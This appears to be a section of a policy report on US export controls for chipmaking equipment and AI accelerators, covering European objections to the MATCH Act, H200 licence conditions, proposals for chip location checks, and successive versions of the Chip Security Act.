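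NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported in June that Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice within a short period to argue against the bill. They object mainly to the US making the decision. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship EUV machines to China and has restricted some DUV machines since 2023. In November its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the bill infringed Dutch sovereignty and harmed other European countries too, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

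Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden then backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that there was no leakage through Europe. Several ministers raised the bill directly with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Germany has companies to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned of disruption to global supply chains.

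On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". President Macron, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress the same week (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and Jetten announced his own direct appeal.

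These are protests against a bill, and no government has yet had to decide whether to tell a company to disobey. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) suggests that the EU is at least considering a stronger response. It could use the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which permits tariffs and other countermeasures against a country that uses trade measures to force a policy on the EU or a member state.

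The Netherlands also risks Chinese retaliation if it gives in to US pressure. Reiners thinks Beijing could make an example of the country to discourage others from siding with Washington. China did something similar in October 2025, when it blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker. European carmakers ran short of basic chips as a result.

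### What the EU's blocking statute could do

The EU has had its own version of Britain's 1980 Act since 1996. Its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, prohibits EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which covers US sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR. The statute also prevents EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses caused by those laws. It applies to companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American groups.

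Extending it would be fairly easy. The European Commission can add a foreign law that applies extraterritorially and harms EU interests, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission adopted new entries on Iran in June 2018, and they took effect that August. It could add the MATCH Act, or particular paragraphs of the EAR, in the same way.

The effect on companies is much less certain. Total, Siemens and others left Iran after 2018 despite the statute, because they had more to lose in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can end a contract without giving a reason, but may have to prove that it was not complying with US sanctions if the evidence suggests it was. The court also let national judges weigh the company's likely losses. ASML's losses would include access to its own light sources, so it would have a strong case for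 an exemption from the Commission.

A listing could even make ASML's position worse. The Commission treats applying for a US licence as complying with the listed law, so ASML would need the Commission's permission before applying for one to service a machine in Shanghai. If the Commission listed a mandate for location checks, the Munich chip designer might have to show that it had added the check for commercial reasons, and the statute would not help it find a foundry willing to make the chip without it.

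### Would companies remove American technology?

Critics of broad US controls often warn that foreign companies will respond by designing American parts out of their products. The best precedent is the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites and their components onto its munitions list, which had stricter licensing and no *de minimis* allowance. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, developed a line of satellites without controlled American parts and sold them to Chinese customers. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in 2007. The company abandoned the line in 2013, after US officials found that an American supplier had sold components for it without the proper licences.

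So companies will remove American inputs if the market is large enough, but it takes years and they may not fully succeed. The satellite maker also had an easier task than a chip company would, because it had to replace only parts, not the machines that made them. A toolmaker faces a circular problem under the 2024 rules, because its machines need chips from a factory without American tools, and nobody outside China is close to building an advanced one. C.C. Wei said in 2020 that TSMC wasn't trying to build one. New tools can also take many years to develop. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV in 2019.

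Allied companies show little sign so far of replacing American tools because of export controls. France and the Netherlands hosted a summit on 2 December to reduce Europe's technological dependence, with an industry coalition that includes ASML, Siemens and the AI company Mistral. The summit aimed to start new investment projects, which is still far from building a production line without American equipment.

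China is the clearest case of substitution. Its government has pressed chipmakers to buy domestic equipment for new factories, and Chinese researchers reportedly had an EUV prototype by early 2025, though it could not make working chips. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales will only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Dassen has an interest in those sales, but he is probably right that limits strengthen the incentive to build domestic tools.

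Supporters of the MATCH Act can answer that China wants its own tools whatever the allies do, so continued sales help its chip factories without changing that goal. Baumgartner's text also says that Chinese toolmakers should not have American or allied components, which would slow China's replacement of foreign tools. The main question is whether losing foreign parts and servicing slows Chinese toolmakers more than a captive home market speeds them up. The answer could easily differ between etching machines, where Chinese companies already compete, and EUV lithography, where they have no product to sell.

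A threshold of zero also gives allied toolmakers little reason to start replacing American parts unless they expect to replace them all. A toolmaker that replaces half gains nothing legally, since one remaining chip can bring the machine under US law.

### From chipmaking machines to AI chips

The equipment controls restrict what a few allied companies can sell to China, but a worldwide feature mandate would also affect what allied customers could buy for use in their own countries. A hospital group in Rotterdam has no stake in ASML's Chinese sales, but it might object strongly to an AI computer that reports its location to an American server or needs periodic authorisation to keep running. European ministers who already resent US control over exports would then hear complaints from voters and companies in every member state, including states with no chip industry.

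The Dutch deal of 2024 suggests a way to reduce that opposition. BIS could exempt countries that required an equivalent feature under their own law, and those countries' agencies could run the landmark servers or hold the signing keys. Norway, for example, might more readily accept a location check run from Oslo than one run from California.

But exemptions are riskier for chips than for lithography machines. An EUV machine weighs more than 150 tonnes and needs regular servicing by ASML's engineers, so smugglers could hardly move one to China and keep it running. A few people can carry AI chips across a border, and the chips will work without the manufacturer's help. If one exempt country accepted a weak location check, smugglers would buy there. Washington would therefore have to insist that allies require nearly identical chip features and inspect how each ally enforced them, which is the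 part of the MATCH Act that the Dutch find hardest to accept.

The timetable would also have to be much longer. A government can rewrite an export list in 150 or 240 days, but somebody has to develop chips with authorisation circuits before a government can require them.

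## The H200 licences and the power to attach conditions

BIS can grant export licences only to sellers who accept its conditions, which lets it influence a product without regulating its design. In January 2026 it offered conditional licences for sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia accelerator, to China. The conditions covered testing, volume and customers, but none required Nvidia to change the chip.

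### Where the power comes from

ECRA explicitly lets the commerce secretary require licences and impose "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" in connection with them (50 U.S.C. § 4813). The secretary can also suspend or revoke licences, demand information from people in any country, and create exceptions. Congress did not specify what a condition may cover. The power to impose conditions is still a stronger legal basis for requiring a location check than the catch-all power to take other necessary action, because Congress named conditions and expected them to bind foreigners.

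Under section 750.7 of the EAR, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described, so BIS might not need to attach a condition about design. If the Munich company applied to send Malaysia an accelerator with a working location check, and BIS approved, the licence would not cover the same accelerator without the check.

BIS can also bargain with applicants. Before it refuses an application, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The Munich company could promise a firmware update in that time, but not a new circuit.

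Most conditions concern what people do with a product. BIS used to write bans on military use and unauthorised resale into many licences. *Standard License Condition FAQs* (BIS, 2014) explains that BIS dropped most of these in December 2014 because they repeated the regulations. BIS can still require reports from the buyer, or forbid a company from sharing technology with employees from particular countries. The condition closest to continuous monitoring applies to satellites. An exporter who sends one abroad for launch must arrange for the US Defense Department to monitor the launch activities.

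### Whom a condition binds

The exporter who holds the licence is responsible for its conditions, except those that BIS directs at somebody else, such as the buyer. The exporter must tell the buyer about the conditions in writing and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement.

Suppose the Munich company sells 1,000 accelerators at $20,000 each to a Malaysian data centre, on condition that the data centre keeps the location check running. If the data centre switches the check off, it violates ECRA. According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so here it could reach $40 million. A person who broke the condition wilfully could also face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can revoke the licence without notice, which would stop further shipments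 but would not disable the chips already in Malaysia. If the Munich company had lied in its application about whether the check worked, the licence would be void from the day BIS issued it.

Resale makes the condition harder to maintain. If the data centre sold the chips to another Malaysian company, it would need a new licence, and BIS could repeat the condition. If it sold them to a Norwegian company for use in Norway, it would generally need no licence, and the buyer would not have agreed to the condition. BIS could forbid that resale in the original licence. The ban on dealing in goods involved in an export violation, also in the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, would then cover a Norwegian buyer only if it knew about the breach.

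Licence conditions can also lapse: under section 750.7(i), they no longer bind exporters and foreign buyers once the goods could go to the same place without a licence. When BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a favoured country group in July 2026, as diplomatic relations improved, it may have helped to free data centres in Abu Dhabi from conditions they had accepted earlier, at least where no other licence requirement applied. A location check that depended on those conditions would have become voluntary as a side effect.

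### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS implemented this in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review.

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, roughly 15,800, and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. The applicant has to certify the following:

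| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Testing | An independent US laboratory reviews every shipment inside the United States and confirms the chip's specifications |
| Volume | China and Macau receive at most half as much computing power, from that product, as customers in the United States have received |
| Supply | The sale delays no American orders and takes no foundry capacity from chips for American users |
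| Customers | No military or other prohibited user gets the chips or remote access to them, and the buyer screens its own customers |
| Remote users | The applicant lists cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Trained models | A cloud provider does not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application left out, unless BIS agrees |

The volume limit is generous. For 600,000 H200s to go to China, American customers would need to have received 1.2 million since the product's launch.

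The government collected its share through an import duty rather than a licence condition. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shanghai would not normally be subject to an American import duty. But the laboratory has to test the chip in the United States, and the duty applies when it arrives there. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications, which probably explains the use of an import duty.

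The detour also changes the basis of jurisdiction. A chip in an American laboratory is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, so BIS did not need the direct product rule to license its export. But the rule kept Nvidia from avoiding the laboratory and the duty by shipping chips directly from Taiwan to China, because those shipments require a licence that BIS still refuses by default.

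BIS could adapt the testing condition to a feature mandate fairly easily. The laboratory must confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" that the exporter described, and a location check could be one of them. In its press release, BIS said the tests would verify the chip's "performance and security", but all the measurements it named in the rule concern performance. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. Sampling works for processing speed, which hardly varies between chips of one model, but is less reassuring for a security feature that somebody can later disable by changing the firmware.

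### What reached China

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for them for months. The arrangement infuriated "China hawks" who wanted to deny Chinese AI companies computing power, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The conditions did little to address that objection because they limited who could use the chips but not what a permitted user could train. Ten thousand H200s could train a model at the EU's systemic-risk level in about a month.

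Even strict conditions depend on the officials who apply them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

The Chinese government turned out to be the greater obstacle. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal". By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside mainland China to leave room for domestic chipmakers there.

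This conflicted with the American rule. BIS would consider sales to ByteDance in China case by case but still presumed it should refuse sales to a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia. Hong Kong suited both governments because it lies outside the mainland's customs border but counts as part of China under US export law.

Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that covered all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia did not count most of them as sales in that quarter, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

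On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia stopped even though Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). So at the start of December the US licensing route had produced some sales but no continuing trade, and the pending defence bill was expected to add new limits.

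### Permission for secure data centres and suitable chips

BIS has come closer to requiring a location check in another programme, its validated end-user system. Under this system, BIS approves a customer in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it without individual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix had this status for their factories in China. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created a version for data centres called the National Validated End User.

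To qualify, a data-centre company had to be able to verify that its chips had not left the approved country. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS explicitly mentioned timing a chip's replies as one possible method. The White House said that an approved company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. But BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody learned whether data centres would have accepted the checks in exchange for this access.

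This condition applied to the data centre, which could have met it with existing chips. BIS has also based permission on the product itself. Its Notified Advanced Computing exception lets sellers ship certain chips after notifying BIS and giving it a chance to object. Eligibility depends on properties such as processing power, performance density and whether the maker designed the chip for data centres. Meeting these criteria makes a chip less useful for AI, whereas adding a location check would make it easier to trace without changing its performance.

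Encryption offers a better precedent. In 2016 BIS stopped treating transfers of controlled, unclassified technical data as exports if the sender kept the data encrypted to a high standard from sender to recipient. According to Burga, all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise it. BIS got companies to change what they sold without ordering them to. Their task was easier than a chip designer's would be, though, because they could add established encryption methods in software.

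### Limits on combining chips

When BIS revised the AI chip rule in October 2023, it also asked the public to suggest technical ways to stop people from using large numbers of controlled chips together to train powerful general-purpose AI models, while leaving the chips usable for smaller jobs.

Such a limit could work because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypting the connections between chips, so that a chip communicates only with approved partners. A regulator could then cap how many chips can work together. A designer could also sell chips in fixed sets that exchange data quickly within the set but slowly with any chip outside it. A hospital could run a diagnostic model on one set, but training a single large model across a thousand sets would be very slow.

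BIS's later AI chip rules contain no such limit. For the H200, the laboratory measures connection speeds, but BIS set no maximum. The November 2026 rule on data centres relies on the shipper's knowledge instead of a limit inside the chip. Burga says BIS was interested in making controls depend on security features but lacked the money and staff to develop many of them.

### Easier export for chips with security features

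Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a way to give chip companies a commercial reason to add these features. His proposal builds on the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s per buyer. Burga feared that smugglers would set up shell companies, each with its own allowance. He would cut the allowance to about 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling. Buyers there could still receive the full amount if the chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS.

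BIS would certify each chip model once, not each shipment. The draft rule has two starting dates:

- From 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify if the exporter and BIS could regularly verify that it had not moved to a forbidden destination.
- From 10 months after publication, it could also qualify through a feature that made it much less useful for prohibited work, for example by slowing it down when someone revoked its operating licence.

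Either feature would be enough, but tampering with it would have to be difficult or leave evidence. The designer would have to prove that the feature worked, and exporters would have to report any successful attack. BIS could withdraw the certificate if the protection failed.

The first date is plausible for Nvidia's recent chips, which already have most of what a location check needs. The second looks too early for a lock that could resist a determined owner, given the estimate that such mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop. Burga accepts that some of these mechanisms would need years of research, which is partly why he prefers an incentive to a general mandate. He considers a mandate reasonable for location checks based on timing, but thinks one covering less mature features could force companies to adopt commercially unviable technology. He would not use certificates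 to allow sales to China or Russia, whose governments have the resources to defeat the protections.

BIS has since removed most of the Diffusion Rule, so the proposal would need a new legal form. The stricter November 2026 rule may have made that easier. Buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, all on Burga's list of risky destinations, now generally need a licence to buy any number of chips, unless they have an American parent. BIS could create an exception that let them buy a limited number of certified chips without a licence. Companies would then see certification as a relaxation of the rules, whereas Burga's original version began by taking away something they already had.

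### Where the incentive runs out

Such an exception is legally safer than an order to redesign chips, because BIS would be using its explicit power to create exceptions and would not have to argue that the catch-all power extends to product design. A company that disliked the terms could leave its chip unchanged and apply for a licence in the usual way, so it would have weaker grounds for a legal challenge.

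The incentive grows with the difference between the two routes. Burga valued 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so the extra 1,500 chips under his plan would be worth $37.5 million a year for each customer that wanted them. Nvidia could spread the engineering cost over many customers, but the Munich company might have only two or three. If BIS approved ordinary licences quickly, even Nvidia would have little reason to do the engineering.

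The incentive disappears where a sale needs no licence, as with sales to the Norwegian company for its own use, to data centres in the United States, and to most American cloud companies in Malaysia. A designer might still add the feature for its own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that monitoring inside the chip could help Nvidia enforce its terms of service, which restrict the use of its gaming chips in data centres. But a company that wants to protect its prices has no particular reason to tell BIS where a Norwegian customer keeps its accelerators. To require that, the United States would need either a much wider licence requirement or a statutory duty like the one the sponsors of the Chip Security Act have proposed.

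## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require companies to guard advanced AI chips against smuggling whenever they ship them abroad, even if the shipment needs no export licence. BIS can already make a location check a condition of a licence, but a sale to a Norwegian company that will use the chips itself in Norway needs no licence. The bill would cover that sale. It is the closest Congress has come to a worldwide requirement for AI chips, although House members have weakened it since 2025 and no version directly orders chipmakers to build a lock into their chips.

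### From location checks to audits

Senator Cotton introduced the first version on 8 May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip before its export, reexport or in-country transfer. Licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

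A second stage could have gone much further. Within a year, the secretary would have had to study additional mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Slowing or disabling a smuggled chip would fit that description. The study could also have considered mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy objective the secretary thought appropriate. If the secretary found any of these mechanisms appropriate, chips would have needed them within two years of the study. BIS could therefore probably have required licence-enforcing chips without going back to Congress.

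House members then rewrote the bill. A July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) extended the first deadline to a year and let on-site audits count as a chip security mechanism. An August amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) still required a mechanism that "permits location verification". Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the mechanism must instead enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

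The March version of the Chip Security Act requires only that a mechanism show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, such as China. A location check should also reveal if somebody sends a chip meant for Oslo to Singapore.

Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered another version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives several examples of acceptable mechanisms:

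- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another organisation the secretary considers reliable;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that the secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

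Companies could use the first two without changing the chip. Commerce would choose which methods to accept and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

| | May 2025, Senate | March 2026, House committee | June 2026, defence-bill amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern | The same, if consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
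| Duty to report tampering or suspected diversion | Required | Required | Commerce may include it |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

The June text gives Commerce much more freedom than the March version, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, Commerce first recommends a set of mechanisms to Congress and then imposes requirements consistent with that recommendation. If Commerce recommended only audits, it would not have to require location checks.

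If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by 18 July 2027, propose a rule by 16 September and issue a final rule by 20 December. The first study of "enhanced" mechanisms would be due in December 2028, and Commerce could require those mechanisms as late as December 2030. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, thinks these deadlines are far too late and wants Commerce to act well before them. The later dates for enhanced mechanisms, however, allow for the years that licence-enforcing hardware would take to develop.

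### A lock is neither required nor banned

Nothing in the June text "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofenced chip works only inside a permitted area.) The July 2025 draft had nearly the same clause, so the committee's March version probably did too.

A run-time authorisation is a kill switch in this sense, because the chip slows or stops when the authorisation runs out. But under the clause, Congress would neither order Commerce to require locks nor forbid it from doing so. Another item in the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under ECRA, so if BIS can already make a lock a condition of a licence, it would probably keep that power.

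It is less clear whether the bill would give Commerce a new power to require locks. An official who wanted them could point to the second stage, in which the secretary may require enhanced mechanisms after studying any appropriate method of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A chip company would have a good reply, because House members removed the May 2025 references to verifying workloads and modifying functionality, removed the broad national security purpose, and added the kill-switch clause. These changes suggest that they considered locks and decided against them.

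The first stage almost certainly excludes locks, because it covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and nobody yet has a working lock that could resist a determined owner. Commerce would also not have to require any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Nvidia's recent chips already hold a suitable key, so software may be enough to check their location. A designer whose chips have no such key could rely on audits.

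### Which chips the bill would cover

The May 2025 version applied to everything in ECCN 3A090, in the matching entry for computers and in some related entries, including powerful gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. The June text excludes products that their makers did not design or market for data centres, along with ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It also adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", so products would still be covered if BIS renumbered an entry.

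The bill's reach over chips made outside the United States depends on the direct product rule. The bill takes its definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer from the Export Control Reform Act, which applies the last two to items under US export controls. A bare accelerator made in Taiwan and shipped to Norway normally falls under those controls through the AI chip version of the direct product rule. Because that version now covers chips bound for any country, the bill would apply almost everywhere without a new claim of jurisdiction.

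The table shows how this would work for a data-centre chip made in Taiwan. "Yes" in the last column means some approved mechanism, which might be an audit.

| Sale or use | Export licence needed under the November 2026 rule? | Security mechanism needed under the June text? |
|---|---|---|
| To a Norwegian company for its own use in Norway | No | Yes |
| To an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if the shipper files reports | Yes |
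| To a Malaysian company for its own use in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| To a data centre in Texas | No | No |
| Already running in Norway, with no change of user or use | No | No |

The bill would therefore fill the largest gap in BIS's licensing power. It would also cover resold chips. If a Malaysian data centre sold its accelerators to a Norwegian company, the shipment would be a reexport, and the chips would still need a mechanism even though the Norwegian buyer never agreed to a licence condition.

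But this reach depends on a regulation that BIS can change. If BIS returned the AI chip rule to its October 2023 scope, the sale from Taiwan to Norway could fall outside the bill without a vote in Congress. The July 2025 draft explicitly authorised the secretary to issue "a Foreign Direct Product Rule" for these chips if it was necessary to prevent diversion or keep American chips competitive. The June text refers only to the secretary's powers under ECRA. The change makes little practical difference for now, because BIS already has a worldwide rule for AI chips, but the earlier wording would have given that rule explicit support from Congress.

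The bill does not cover sales within the United States, because the duty arises only when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip abroad. Under the June text, Congress is also not directing Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. Smugglers could still buy chips from an American data centre. Exporting them without the required mechanism would be illegal, but someone already breaking export law is unlikely to install it.

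Congress also chose not to make foundries check chips for a mechanism. The June text does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to companies that only manufacture chips, so TSMC would have no such duty. The duty would fall on the companies that design, ship or resell the chips. Commerce could demand information from almost anyone involved, including manufacturers and data centre guards. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, but would not have to.

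Some provisions could cause friction with allies, and others might reduce it. An American cloud company in Johor could sign a statement that it still had all its chips, while a Malaysian competitor could do so only if the commerce secretary considered it reliable. But Commerce would have to explain how its rules would work in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders, and be flexible where those laws required it. Norway, for example, could use that provision to ask for a server in Oslo.

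Commerce would also have to publish a proposed rule and consult the public, which ECRA does not normally require. The first report to Congress would have to consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, much as Burga proposed. A company that broke the rules would face ECRA's existing penalties.

Huawei would have little reason to obey, and the bill partly allows for this. Each year the secretary would compare foreign AI chips with American ones. The secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, but only after finding that ECRA's other powers had not dealt with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. If Ascend processors without tracking took Nvidia's customers in Malaysia, Nvidia could ask for a waiver, but it would probably have to wait until BIS had tried to stop the Ascend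 sales.

### Smuggling cases and the Nvidia scandal

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment made the effort more urgent. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, spoke of keeping exported chips away from the Chinese military. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives the result as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. The bill had support from both parties long before the indictment.

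The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, describes recent smuggling cases. In one, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere. In another, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 each, roughly the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 items may have been servers.

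The dummy servers matter for the choice between mechanisms because an auditor who counts boxes and reads labels could mistake a dummy for the real thing, but a dummy without the chip's secret key could not sign a reply to a landmark server. Rehman raises a related problem with the word "periodic". A data centre operator who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow hardware or hide incriminating equipment. She would add random or very short-notice inspections, like those that nuclear inspectors carry out. The bill's wording permits these but doesn't require them.

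The scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the bill a second push. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he may have had an affair with an alleged Chinese spy (Ruwitch, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*). The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO* reports that the Chinese government denied she was a spy and called the allegations a smear. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive (PBS News, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*). Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

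Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. Senator Jim Banks accused him of dismissing national security warnings, according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026). The Senate's next targets for testimony were cabinet officials and Nvidia's board, according to Touchberry's *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony* (2026).

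The main effect of the alleged affair was probably to weaken Nvidia's lobbying, since it has no bearing on whether tracking works. In 2025 the company, with White House support, had helped get another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence package. Banks reminded Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

### The defence bill

Supporters want to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill because Congress passes one every year and presidents rarely want to veto it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks President Trump will have to sign almost anything attached to the bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July.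 That version authorises about $1.15 trillion and includes a disputed law on voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), so the two chambers had to negotiate over other issues as well as chips.

Tim Scott endorsed the three chip measures on 3 December, removing their last known obstacle. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment.

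Faisal says the Chip Security Act requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice between checking chips and auditing buyers. As of 4 December there was no final text or vote, so the kill-switch clause and the deadlines could still change.

Marketplace reports that before the 3 December hearing, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected dealmaking and policy concessions, with Trump getting Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers getting more control over the technology. Scott's agreement makes passage more likely, but it doesn't settle how strict the final text will be.

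Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill is looser than that, because an audited chip would need no tag. It is also broader, because most of the chips it covers are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States.

### Whether tracking would work

Industry opposition has focused on feasibility as well as cost. Rehman assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, was mainly responsible for the longer deadlines. The revisions also suggest what companies were worried about. They would require Commerce to protect confidential information and to consider how enhanced mechanisms would affect performance and what it would cost to add or defeat them.

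Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who supports the bill, said the company told him the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November. Nvidia may have meant only that it could write the software, not that smugglers would be unable to defeat it.

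Nvidia's products are better evidence. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server data and communication delays to check whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Faisal adds that the system can track processors for US government audits.

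So basic location checks are feasible on at least some chips today, and Nvidia can impose them by contract. But 100,000 chips is only a sixth of the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November. The requirement also applies to neoclouds, which Nvidia can identify, while a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and sends them to Shenzhen has no reason to install the software. The bill would help by making the reseller responsible too.

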